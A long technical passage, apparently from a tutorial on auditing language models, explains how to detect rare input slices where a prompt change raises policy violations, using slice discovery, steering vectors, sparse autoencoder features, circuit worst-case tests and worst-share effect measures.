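When a slice is rare, even a low error rate can fill it with wrong matches. A million messages include about 2,000 low-resource medical prompts. If SemSlicer caught 95% of them and wrongly accepted 1% of everything else, it would return 1,900 correct prompts and nearly 10,000 wrong ones, and the measured effect would fall from 40 points to about 6. If 1% of messages are in the low-resource language, filtering by language first would cut the wrong prompts to about 80 at the same error rates. People should still check a sample of the matches.

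Sometimes the auditor has examples of a slice but can't describe the rule that defines it. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* trains a small classifier to recognize the slice, asking a person to label only the examples the classifier is least certain about. In an experiment on online comments, the classifier recognized one slice with 86% accuracy using 250 labels out of a possible 12,504. A few hundred labels also worked well for comments about women or Christians, but even 1,000 barely helped for comments that readers had marked as sad. Accuracy is a poor measure for very rare slices, because a classifier that places every input outside a 0.2% slice is still 99.8% accurate.

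Finally, the auditor tests the rule once, after fixing the number of prompts, the scoring method and the effect size that would count. Fifty fresh pairs would give a standard error of about 7 points for the low-resource slice, which is small enough to confirm a 40-point effect. If five rules have survived, the auditor needs to correct for five tests, not 1,000. An auditor who changes a rule after seeing the result has to collect new prompts and test again.

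Prompts that only partly fit the rule are worth including, such as medical questions in English and non-medical questions in the low-resource language. If the effect also appeared in the non-medical questions, the rule would be too narrow.

### Planted slices and the value of finding nothing

Testing a discovered slice on fresh prompts can show that it is false, but can't show whether the search missed real ones. To estimate how often a search misses real slices, researchers plant some and count how many it recovers. SpotCheck, the benchmark from *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022), uses artificial images in which a model has to detect a square. As *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) explains, researchers vary properties such as the background and train the model to fail on chosen combinations. They then measure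 the share of planted failures that a method finds and the share of its reported failures that are false. In these tests, a single planted failure was easier to find than several, so tests with only one may overstate how well a method works.

An auditor can test the search by planting effect slices, which requires no retraining. For example, they could choose gardening questions in Welsh, take their recorded scores with the claim, and change a random 40% of them to violations. Someone who doesn't know which slice was changed then runs the whole search. Repeating this with different slice sizes and effects gives a recovery rate for each combination. The planted slices should be as rare as those the auditor worries about. In Domino's tests, "rare" slices made up 1% to 10% of their class, while the low-resource medical slice is 0.2% of all inputs.

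The recovery rate determines how reassuring an empty result is. Imagine an auditor who thinks there is a 50% chance that a dangerous slice exists. If the search finds such slices 36% of the time, as Domino did in its tests, and reports nothing, the probability falls only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.64}{0.5 \times 0.64 + 0.5} \approx 39\%.$$

At a recovery rate of 90%, it would fall to 9%. Eyuboglu and colleagues themselves warn that tools like Domino could give people a false sense of security.

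Some slices can't be found, however high a method's average recovery rate. *GH-ESD* (2025), which describes a method for finding slices in object detection, notes that statistical analysis may miss failures that the test data underrepresent. If the prompts include nothing in Swahili, no algorithm will find a problem with Swahili prompts. The search settings can also exclude small groups. *AutoSlicer* (2022) saves time by dropping slices below a minimum size. In a sample of 10,000 prompts, a minimum of 50 would exclude the low-resource medical slice before its effect was tested.

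Planted slices probably make a search look better than it is, because somebody had to define them, and real slices may not match any concept that people have a word for. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that AI systems can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray using features that people have not yet been able to see. A slice that depended on such a feature might form a clear cluster, but the auditor still couldn't write the rule needed to collect fresh examples.

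## Testing features inside the model across contexts

Every test so far has changed the prompt. A developer, or anyone who downloads an open model, can also change the model's activations while it runs. They could, for example, test whether an internal feature for "this user is a professional" causes the violations. The effects of these changes also vary between prompts, and averages hide the variation in much the same way.

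A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the model toward a behavior. A *sparse autoencoder feature* is one of the directions that a small extra network breaks the activations into. *Ablation* means removing a feature or component, or replacing its output with a neutral value, to see what changes. A *circuit* is a small set of the model's components and connections that researchers think performs a particular task.

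### Steering vectors

The most common way to make a steering vector starts from questions with two possible answers, only one of which shows the behavior. The researcher runs the model on each question followed by each answer and averages the differences between the activations:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-)\big],$$

where $x_i$ is a question, $y_i^+$ is the answer that shows the behavior, $y_i^-$ is the other answer, and $a$ is the activations at the chosen layer. When the model answers a new question, the researcher adds $\lambda v$ to its activations. A larger $\lambda$ pushes harder, and a negative one pushes against the behavior.

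Early studies mostly reported the average result. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual questions instead, using 40 datasets and two models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question they measured the model's preference for the answer that shows the behavior,

$$m = \text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-),$$

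where a logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. They repeated this for seven values of $\lambda$ between −1.5 and 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope is the question's *steerability*. If it is negative, the vector pushes the model away from the behavior it should encourage.

In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, partly because of the position of the answer. The researchers had randomized whether option A or option B showed the behavior, so the vector should not have favored either letter. Yet some vectors worked much better when B showed the behavior, and others when A did. Few auditors would think to list "questions where the answer is B" as a slice. Where the options were "Yes" and "No", it also mattered which one showed the behavior. These factors explained much of the variation in some datasets and little of it in others.

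Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested seven ways of writing the prompts used to produce a steering vector, on Llama 2 7B and 36 datasets of the same kind. Averaged over the datasets, all seven versions shifted the model in the intended direction. But the model shifted the wrong way on 29% to 43% of the test questions, depending on the version. For individual datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. These figures count shifts of any size, so they overstate how often steering noticeably backfires.

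In a follow-up master's thesis, Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found two signs of an unreliable vector that a researcher can check before using it. The first is disagreement among the differences that make up the average. If they point in many directions, their mean represents few of them well. The second is overlap between the two sets of activations along the steering direction, which the thesis measures as

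$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}},$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the mean positions of the two sets and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are their standard deviations. A small $d'$ goes with weak effects and many questions that move the wrong way. More data probably wouldn't help much, because the vectors for most datasets had nearly stopped changing after about 150 examples.

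The thesis used the same single model, but *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple measures of separation also correlate with steerability across several model families. An auditor can use either study's findings to identify behaviors whose vectors are likely to be unreliable, but not to predict which prompts a vector will fail on.

Results in logits also need converting. With two possible answers, the probability of the one that shows the behavior is $1/(1+e^{-m})$. Raising $m$ by 1 takes this from 50% to 73% if the model was undecided, but only from 0.7% to 1.8% if $m$ started at −5. The scale can even reverse the sign of an average. Suppose every prompt in the invented audit has exactly its slice's violation rate. On the logit scale, the profession claim adds 3.57 in the low-resource medical slice and subtracts 1.84 in the English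 one. The average over all inputs is

$$0.2\% \times 3.57 - 0.8\% \times 1.84 \approx -0.008,$$

so the claim appears to make the model very slightly safer, although it increases the number of violations by about a quarter. An auditor who wants to know how often the model will misbehave should average probabilities.

Steering can also change behaviors unintentionally. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviors affected the others in three open models. Side effects were widespread and often lopsided. For example, steering toward one behavior could strengthen a second even though steering toward the second weakened the first. The similarity between two steering vectors explained at most 23% of these effects. An auditor therefore has to measure side effects directly in the slices that matter, since they may vary between prompts as much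 as the intended effect does.

### Sparse autoencoder features

The texts that activate a sparse autoencoder feature are an unreliable guide to what it does. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts on which it is strongest, then check the name by steering with it at one typical strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) shows how this can go wrong by varying the strength and combination of features, some of which were strongest on passages where an AI explains that it is only an AI. Steering with those features instead produced a contemplative voice in one model and a collective "we" in another.

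*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) introduces Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, a method for measuring how a feature's effect varies. The method removes the same feature in many contexts and compares the results.

The comparison needs the right baseline. A sparse autoencoder reproduces the activations imperfectly, so swapping the original activations for a reconstruction without the feature would change two things at once. The researchers instead run the model once with the full reconstruction $\hat{h}$ and once with the feature taken out of it. In context $c$, the effect of removing feature $j$ is

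$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \phi\big(\hat{h}^{(c)} - z_j^{(c)} d_j\big) - \phi\big(\hat{h}^{(c)}\big),$$

where $z_j$ is the feature's strength, $d_j$ is its direction, and $\phi$ stands for the rest of the model, which turns activations into a logit for every word in the vocabulary. Removing the feature always moves the activations along the same line. But later layers combine that change with the rest of the prompt, so its effect on the output can differ from one context to the next.

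The effects from all the contexts form a cloud of points. The method first scales each effect to the same length, so that only its direction counts, and then calculates the mean similarity between pairs:

$$C_j = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \cos\big(\Delta_j^{(i)}, \Delta_j^{(k)}\big).$$

A score of 1 means that removing the feature always pushes the output in the same direction. A score near 0 can mean that the effects are scattered or that they cancel out. If removing the feature pushed the output one way in 32 of 64 contexts and exactly the opposite way in the other 32, the score would be −0.02. The method therefore also checks whether the effects lie along one line in opposite directions, form a few clusters, or vary within a small number of dimensions. It classifies effects as diffuse if they fit none of these patterns and are spread over many dimensions.

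Hoang and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. For each of four tasks in which the model has to follow a pattern in the prompt, such as copying a word that appeared earlier or applying a made-up rule, they picked features that were active in nearly all examples. This gave 239 features, counting a feature once for each task it was picked for. The effects of 159 fitted none of the method's categories. Of the other 80, 74 had diffuse effects and only three pushed the output in one consistent direction.

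Yet these features mattered. In one task, the model had to find trigger words in the prompt and give the label that went with them. The test used only examples the model had already answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing nine features together cut it to 18.4%, while removing nine other features of similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average.

A feature that copies words from the prompt can be important without having a consistent effect on any one word. It would raise the logit of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Suppose removing it lowers the logit of the correct word by 5, and the test has 20 prompts with 20 different answers. The logit of each answer then falls by only 0.25 on average across the prompts. Averaging the changes word by word would show almost no effect, even though measuring accuracy might show that the model fails on every prompt.

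Features tied to facts were only somewhat more consistent. The analysis covered 10,632 features that help the model recall which country a city is in and that had enough data. Depending on the type of autoencoder, 14% to 36% had effects that varied within, or nearly within, a few dimensions. Only 25 of the 10,632 had effects in one consistent direction.

These results all come from one layer of one small model, and the prompts were much more regular than ordinary conversation. The analysis also used at most 64 contexts per feature, which is too few to find rare exceptions reliably. A random set of 64 prompts has only a 12% chance of including one from a slice that makes up 0.2% of prompts. Even when the sample includes exceptions, the similarity score can remain high because it is also an average. If 60 contexts pushed the output one way and four pushed it the opposite way, the score would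 still be 0.76.

### Circuits on their worst inputs

To test a circuit, researchers run its components normally and replace the outputs of all other components, often with values from a different prompt. If the model's output barely changes, the circuit seems to account for the behavior. Most studies report how well the circuit preserves the model's output on average.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the inputs on which three published circuits do worst. The best known is a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model, for completing sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a ring to". The right answer is the indirect object, Mary. The second circuit picks the next argument name in the documentation of a computer program, and the third completes a range of years with a later year.

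They measured the gap between the model's output and the circuit's with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_w M(w)\,\ln\frac{M(w)}{C(w)},$$

where $M(w)$ and $C(w)$ are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to the next word $w$. The divergence is zero if the two agree exactly. If the model is certain of a word, a divergence of 5 means that the circuit gives it a probability of 0.7%.

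For each task, the researchers paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacement prompts, making a million pairs. In the main test, the replacement could differ in every detail. In the indirect-object task, for example, it could have a different place and object as well as different names. They also ran a test with replacements that matched the original prompts more closely, as the circuits' discoverers had done.

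| Circuit | Replacement prompts | Mean | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Any | 5.15 | 10.81 | 14.64 |
| Indirect object | Matched | 0.59 | 3.85 | 8.83 |
| Argument name | Any | 3.91 | 9.46 | 12.07 |
| Argument name | Matched | 1.38 | 6.06 | 9.97 |
| Later year | Any | 2.09 | 4.63 | 5.31 |
| Later year | Matched | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The gentler test reduces the indirect-object circuit's mean divergence by 89%, but its maximum by only 40%. Under this test, the circuit's divergence on its worst input is more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. Reporting only the mean of 0.59 would make the circuit look much better than it is.

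The worst inputs look harmless, and many involve a romantic object: "kiss" or "necklace" appears in six of the ten worst pairs in the main test. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. But the worst case is about a basketball, so romance isn't the whole explanation. The test also used only eight objects, and others might be worse.

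The worst cases for the argument-name circuit had a different source. Seven of the ten used the same replacement prompt, and its argument "file" leaked into the circuit's answers. Such a cluster reflects the test as well as the circuit, so it is worth checking whether the worst cases share an input or a replacement.

The later-year circuit performed well, giving the same most likely answer as the model even in its ten worst cases. Its largest divergences came when a prompt with a late starting year, such as 1694, was paired with a replacement with an early one, such as 1601. The researchers point out that this was predictable, because few two-digit endings come after 94 and nearly all come after 01.

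#### How many samples bound a percentile

A sample can miss the worst inputs, so the researchers also worked out how many are enough to bound a percentile. Draw $n$ independent samples and sort them from smallest to largest. To bound the $p$-th percentile, choose a safety margin $\epsilon$ and take the value in position $k = \lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil$. This value is too low only if at least $k$ of the samples fall below the true percentile. Each sample does so with probability $p$, so

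$$P(\text{the bound holds}) = P\big(\text{Binomial}(n, p) \leq k - 1\big).$$

With 1,049 samples, the sixth-largest value bounds the 99th percentile with 95% confidence and a margin of half a percentage point. For the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.05 percentage points, 31,236 samples are enough.

An auditor who can accept a looser bound can use the largest of $n$ sampled values, which exceeds the $p$-th percentile with probability $1 - p^n$. Reaching 95% confidence takes 59 samples for the 95th percentile and 299 for the 99th.

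The rule works only if the samples are independent and each value is exact. The million pairs in this study reuse the same 1,000 prompts, so the researchers counted them as only 1,000 samples. A divergence calculated from the model's probabilities is exact, but a single paired run is not, because it shows only whether two sampled answers differed.

A percentile also doesn't describe the inputs beyond it. The low-resource medical slice makes up 0.2% of inputs, so all of it could lie above the 99th percentile, even if the auditor measured that percentile accurately.

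Extreme scores can also be artifacts. Many studies divide a circuit's error on each prompt by a measure of how much there was to explain. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that these scores vary greatly between prompts even when every prompt gets its own circuit. In one example, the error score was 0.267 for a circuit with 31 connections but rose to around 80 for a larger one, which should have been at least as good. The study raises the possibility that some scores become very large because the denominator is close to zero. An auditor should check the error before division before treating such a prompt as a failure.

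### Circuits on the model's own mistakes

Sometimes the rare group is the model's errors. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether circuits give the same wrong answers as the model. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. The researchers tested circuits on all 884 of these prompts and a sample of 10,000 that the model answered correctly, so that the far more common correct answers would not obscure the results on the errors.

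With the rest of the model's contributions replaced by averages, the circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The original circuit, which researchers had found by hand, matched 99.5% of the correct answers and 15.2% of the errors. Its overall agreement with the model was 98.8%, weighted by how often the model is right and wrong. A rule that always picked the correct name would agree with the model 99.1% of the time but reproduce none of its errors.

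The rarity of errors only partly explains why circuits match a model's errors less often than its correct answers. In one test on science questions, 38% of the examples used to find the circuit were errors, yet the circuit matched 80.3% of correct answers and only 54.4% of errors. Another possible reason is that models tend to make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, so a small inaccuracy in the circuit can change its answer. Comparing errors with correct answers that were equally close reduced several of the gaps on science questions, but gaps remained in every indirect-object test.

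Zhang and colleagues then looked for parts missing from the hand-found circuit. They added 63 rules, each restoring one component at one position in the sentence, and tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts. The share of the model's errors that the circuit matched rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, compared with at most 41.3% for random additions of the same kind. The share of correct answers it matched fell by 0.41 points. In total, the larger circuit matched 137 more errors and 106 fewer correct answers, so its average agreement with the model rose by only 0.12 points, which hides the large improvement on errors.

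Some of the missing parts carried information about the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced this information with what the model would have computed for "snack", the larger circuit returned to the correct name on 107 of the 137 errors. The object shouldn't matter according to the original explanation of the circuit. The effect of replacing the object information fits the earlier finding about kisses and necklaces, although neither study shows what about an object changes the answer.

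A report should give both match rates together, because the gap between them can shrink just because the circuit got worse. For the argument-name circuit found by hand, a different replacement method cut the gap from 41 points to 8, mostly because the circuit began to miss correct answers as well. A high match rate on errors also doesn't prove that a circuit is right, since it might reach the same wrong answer in a different way from the model.

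### When an intervention leaves the normal range

A critic could object that extreme effects such as these are weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use. Adding a large vector or swapping in values from another prompt can produce activations that no real prompt would, and the model's response to them may be meaningless.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that interventions commonly move activations away from their natural distribution. They found this with steering-style changes, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and swaps between prompts. Some published experiments multiply a feature by as much as 15, but even a modest change can move activations outside the distribution. For example, if natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and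 the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc even though each coordinate is within its natural range.

Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless departures, which don't affect the later layers, from "pernicious" ones, which activate pathways that the model doesn't otherwise use. A pernicious intervention may produce the expected answer, which would be misleading evidence about how the model works.

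In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters to find out whether a test can detect these cases. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could become active during an intervention. By turning them off, Liu and Chen could identify which successful interventions had depended on them.

The obvious check, measuring how far the changed activations are from natural ones, did not work. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the distance to the nearest natural activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to look more natural than the others.

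Liu and Chen use a better check, which forces each neuron in the later layers to stay within the range it shows on natural prompts that lead to the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The check scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A more elaborate version helped in only some of these cases.

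In GPT-2 and the Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen 2.5 7B, about 30% did in one grammar test. That test used a method that searches for any change that produces the right answer, and the researchers had barred it from using the direction that carries the information. So the objection is strongest against interventions found by aggressive search and weaker against simple ones. However, the check can miss unusual combinations of neuron values.

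A neuron's normal range, when calculated from all natural prompts, can be too narrow for a rare slice. Liu and Chen set each neuron's upper limit at the 99.9th percentile, so only 0.1% of natural prompts exceed it. If a neuron is unusually active on low-resource medical prompts, which make up 0.2% of inputs, half of those prompts could exceed the limit. The check would then misclassify a real mechanism as an artifact. The auditor should instead calculate the range from natural prompts in the same slice.

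The effect of changing the activations depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* compared feature directions with random directions that distorted the activations equally, and only the feature directions damaged the model's performance on unrelated tasks. Random directions of the same size are a useful control, because an effect that also appears with them is probably due to general disruption. But an effect that appears only with the feature may still be a particular kind of damage, so the auditor should also test unrelated tasks.

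### Testing an internal feature in the audit

Suppose the auditor in the invented audit finds a sparse autoencoder feature that is active when users claim to be professionals. They must first choose which contexts to test. The texts where the feature is strongest may all be English job applications, and a random sample may miss the slice that matters. The auditor should therefore include prompts from every slice on the list and any that slice discovery has suggested. They should also record how often the feature is active in each slice, because removing it does nothing where it is inactive, and those prompts dilute the average effect.

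The auditor then runs each prompt without the intervention and with it at several strengths, and repeats the intervention with a random direction for comparison. An effect that appears at strengths found in natural prompts is better evidence than one that appears only at ten times those strengths.

For each slice, the auditor should keep the whole distribution of effects and report the mean, the share of prompts with effects in each direction, and a high percentile with its bound. Someone should also read the most extreme cases, since that is how the romantic objects were found.

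Scores on two slices can differ by chance, so comparisons between them need a margin of error. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) repeatedly resampled its 200-prompt test sets to see how far two scores for the same circuit could differ by chance. The typical margin was 5.6 percentage points. The study counts a circuit as failing on a new version of a task only if its score falls short by more than such a margin.

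The auditor should test both adding and removing the feature. Adding it to prompts without the claim shows whether the feature can cause violations, and removing it from prompts with the claim shows whether the claim causes violations through the feature. Suppose removal lowers the violation rate in the low-resource medical slice from 42% to 10%. The feature then accounts for 32 of the 40 percentage points that the claim adds there. If the rate fell only to 40%, the claim would be causing violations mostly through something other than the feature.

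The slices also help the developer decide what to do about the feature. If removing it everywhere cancelled the claim's effect completely, and every user made the claim, violations in the low-resource medical slice would fall from 840 to 40 per million inputs. But this would also cancel the claim's safety benefit on English medical prompts, where violations would rise from 80 to 480. Removing the feature only on medical prompts in the low-resource language would prevent the same 800 violations without causing the 400 new ones in English.

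## Measuring the effect on the worst-affected share of inputs

An auditor who can't describe the affected slice can still ask how large the effect is among the inputs it harms most. A high percentile is one measure, but it doesn't reflect how bad the effects beyond it are. The *worst-share effect*, $W(\alpha)$, is the average effect among the worst-affected fraction $\alpha$ of inputs. Financial analysts call this kind of average the conditional value at risk and use it to measure large losses on investments.

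### A tail average

Suppose that positive effects are harmful, as in the invented audit. Let $\tau(X)$ be the conditional effect for inputs with measured characteristics $X$, such as language and topic. Then

$$W(\alpha) = \min_t \left\{ t + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(\tau(X) - t,\, 0)]}{\alpha} \right\}.$$

For each threshold $t$, the formula takes the average amount by which effects exceed $t$ (counting zero for those that don't), divides it by $\alpha$ and adds $t$. The result is smallest at the threshold that separates the worst-affected fraction $\alpha$ of inputs from the rest, where it equals the average effect in that fraction.

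For the worst 1% of inputs in the invented audit, a threshold of $t = 0$ gives 0.2% × 40 / 1% = 8 points. A threshold of 10 gives 16 points and a threshold of −1 gives about 106, so the minimum is 8. The table shows the results for other shares.

| Share $\alpha$ | Worst-affected inputs | $W(\alpha)$ in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | All inputs | 0.04 |
| 10% | Low-resource medical prompts and 9.8% ordinary prompts | 0.8 |
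| 5% | Low-resource medical prompts and 4.8% ordinary prompts | 1.6 |
| 1% | Low-resource medical prompts and 0.8% ordinary prompts | 8 |
| 0.2% | Low-resource medical prompts | 40 |

$W(\alpha)$ is a ceiling on the average effect in every slice that the measured characteristics can define and that contains at least a fraction $\alpha$ of inputs. To see why, take a slice $S$ with share $s \geq \alpha$ and any threshold $t$. Then

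$$\mathbb{E}[\tau(X) \mid S] \;\leq\; t + \mathbb{E}[\max(\tau(X) - t, 0) \mid S] \;\leq\; t + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(\tau(X) - t, 0)]}{s} \;\leq\; t + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(\tau(X) - t, 0)]}{\alpha}.$$

The second step holds because the slice can't contain more than the total excess over $t$. The inequality is true for every $t$, so it is true for the $t$ that gives the minimum. Actual slices may all be below the ceiling. For example, the two medical slices together make up exactly 1% of inputs, but their average effect is 4 points, below the ceiling of 8.

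An overall average gives a much weaker guarantee. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that rewrite their own prompts and tools. These rewrites may improve performance on tasks the agents used to fail while making it worse on others. If the average absolute change across all inputs is at most $\delta$, the average change in a group with share $w$ of the inputs can still be as large as $\delta/w$. In the invented audit, the average absolute effect is 0.12 points, so the limit for a slice with 0.1% of inputs is 120 points, which is too large to rule anything out.

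A large share $\alpha$ dilutes the effect again. Researchers often report the worst 5%, where the 40-point effect in the invented audit would appear as 1.6 points. Between 0.2% and 99.2%, $W(\alpha)$ is 0.08 points divided by $\alpha$. To see the full effect, the auditor has to choose a share no larger than the affected slice, or plot $W(\alpha)$ over a range of shares.

The effect has to be calculated for each kind of prompt before taking the tail. Comparing the worst 1% of violation rates with and without the claim would be a mistake, because the two tails contain different prompts. Without the claim, the English medical prompts have the highest rates, and the worst 1% averages 5.2%. With the claim, the low-resource prompts have the highest rates, and the worst 1% averages 9.2%. The difference is 4 points, half of $W(1\%)$, because the English prompts improve while the others get worse,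 which is the effect-slice problem again.

### Reading off a share

Jeong and Namkoong developed the worst-share effect to test whether a study's findings would hold in a different population. Their *worst-case subpopulation treatment effect* is the largest average effect in any subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the people studied. They show that it equals the tail average above.

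It can differ greatly from the average even for large shares. In one of their examples, a treatment is meant to lower an outcome, and its conditional effects follow a normal distribution with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1. The treatment works on average, but among the worst-affected 90% of people the average effect is about +0.1. (The paper gives 0.184, but its formula gives 0.095.)

$W(\alpha)$ is also an upper limit on the average effect after the mix of inputs changes, as long as no kind of input becomes more than $1/\alpha$ times as common as before. When the low-resource medical slice grew tenfold in the earlier launch example, the average effect rose to 0.76 points, just under $W(10\%) = 0.8$. The auditor could have calculated this limit without knowing which slice would grow. But the limit covers only kinds of input that were in the original data.

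Instead of choosing a share, the auditor can choose a tolerance and find the smallest share at which $W(\alpha)$ stays within it. In the invented audit, a tolerance of 1 point gives a share of 8%, so every definable slice with at least 8% of inputs has an average effect of at most 1 point. Smaller slices could have a larger average effect.

Jeong and Namkoong applied this reading to two studies. Using 2009 survey data on almost 83,000 people, they estimated that Medicaid increased doctor visits on average, an effect significant at the 99% level. The effect was not significant among the 80% of people with the smallest effects. In later years the average effect also lost significance, as groups with larger effects became a smaller part of the population. The second study was an experiment in which calling a program "welfare" instead of "assistance to the poor" made people more likely to say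 the government spent too much on it. This effect remained significant even in the least-affected 20%.

The Medicaid result is weaker evidence than it may seem. An estimate can lose significance because the effect is smaller in the worst-affected group or because the estimate is less precise there, and both happen as the share shrinks. An auditor should therefore report the estimate and its interval at each share, not just the share at which the estimate loses significance.

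Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, use the same idea to certify a model's performance. They replace the effect with the model's expected loss and define

$$\alpha^* = \inf\{\alpha : W(\alpha) \leq \text{largest acceptable loss}\}.$$

A small $\alpha^*$ means the model performs acceptably even on small groups, while a large one means it may fail on a substantial part of the population. In a test of dose-prediction models on 4,788 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, the loss among the worst-affected 5% of patients was up to six times the average. The researchers based the 5% on the size of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over, so the guarantee would cover every group at least that large.

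They also compared four models that classify land use in satellite images, all with an accuracy of about 60% on images from 2013 or earlier. The model with the lowest average loss was not the one with the lowest loss in the tail. On images from 2016 to 2018, the model with the lowest tail loss was right 56% of the time, and the others 51% to 53%. In Africa, where all four did worst, it was right 38% of the time, and the others 31% to 33%. This is only one comparison, but tail loss on the older images predicted which model would do best on the newer ones, and average loss did not.

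For language models, *SHARP* (2026) reports the average harm score on the worst 5% of 901 prompts. Mistral Large and DeepSeek-Chat scored more than three times as high as Claude Sonnet 4.5, although models could look similar on average risk. Like the certificate, this score measures how badly a model behaves, not how much a feature changes its behavior. For that, the auditor would have to use the tail of the paired differences.

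### Harm that the characteristics don't capture

Conditional effects are averages, so they can hide larger effects on individuals. Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, proves that a tail computed from conditional effects can only understate the tail of individual effects. He counts positive effects as beneficial and looks at the lowest ones. With positive effects harmful instead, his theorem says that

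$$W_{\text{individual}}(\alpha) \;\geq\; W(\alpha).$$

This is because the worst-affected individuals can be any prompts, while $W(\alpha)$ covers only groups that the measured characteristics can define. In the earlier example of a split effect, the effect is 80 points on half of the low-resource medical prompts and zero on the other half. If the auditor has recorded only language and topic, the conditional effect is still 40 points, so $W(0.1\%)$ is 40. But the worst-affected 0.1% of individual prompts have an average effect of 80.

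For people, even a perfect randomized experiment can't measure how much a treatment harms the worst-affected individuals. In Kallus's example, outcomes with and without treatment follow the same normal distribution with standard deviation 1, so the average effect is zero. If each person's two outcomes are always equal, nobody is harmed. If they are exact opposites, the worst-affected 10% lose 3.5 points on average. The experiment would produce the same distribution of data in both cases.

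Kallus also limits how much harm can be hidden:

$$W_{\text{individual}}(\alpha) - W(\alpha) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{2\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{standard deviation of individual effects given } X\big].$$

In the example with the split slice, individual effects have a standard deviation of 40 points in the low-resource medical slice and, for simplicity, zero elsewhere, so the average standard deviation over all inputs is 0.08 points. At $\alpha = 0.1\%$ the limit is 40 points, which is exactly the amount hidden. At 1% the limit is 4 points, although nothing is hidden at that share. With a language model, the auditor can estimate these standard deviations by running some prompts repeatedly.

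His case study used a large French experiment on counseling for unemployed people. He estimated that switching from counseling by private agencies to a similar program run by a public agency would raise the share of people back in work within six months by 1.22 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.35 to 2.8. But with 90% confidence, the average effect was negative for some group containing about 56% of the people, even though a policymaker might have concluded from the overall estimate that the switch was harmless or slightly helpful.

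That doesn't mean the switch would harm 56% of people, since some members of a group with a negative average may benefit. The result also depended on which recorded characteristics Kallus used. When he used only age, high school dropout status, African origin and residence in the Paris region, he found no significant harm. An auditor who finds a small worst-share effect should therefore report which characteristics the analysis used.

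### Estimating the tail

The auditor has to estimate the conditional effects. One approach, called a *plug-in* estimate, is to train a model to predict the effect from each prompt's characteristics and then average the largest predictions. Any error in these predictions carries over to the estimate. If the training data contains few low-resource medical prompts and the model predicts an effect of only 10 points for them, the plug-in estimate of $W(0.2\%)$ will be 10 instead of 40.

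*Debiasing* corrects this with observed outcomes. Jeong and Namkoong, Kallus, and Li and colleagues all use versions of it. With paired runs, the estimate is

$$\hat{W}(\alpha) = \text{average prediction in the predicted worst group} + \text{average of } (d_i - \hat{\tau}(X_i)) \text{ in that group},$$

where $\hat{\tau}(X_i)$ is the predicted effect and $d_i$ is the paired difference. In the example, the differences would average about 40 points, so the correction adds 30. As with the R-learner, the prediction for each prompt comes from a model trained on other prompts.

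The predictions cancel out of this formula, leaving the average observed difference in the group. They only determine which prompts are in the group, and small mistakes in that selection have little effect on the estimate because they mostly swap prompts whose effects are close to the threshold. In the "welfare" experiment, estimates of conditional effects differed by a factor of up to 25 between types of prediction model, but estimates of the worst-share effect were similar.

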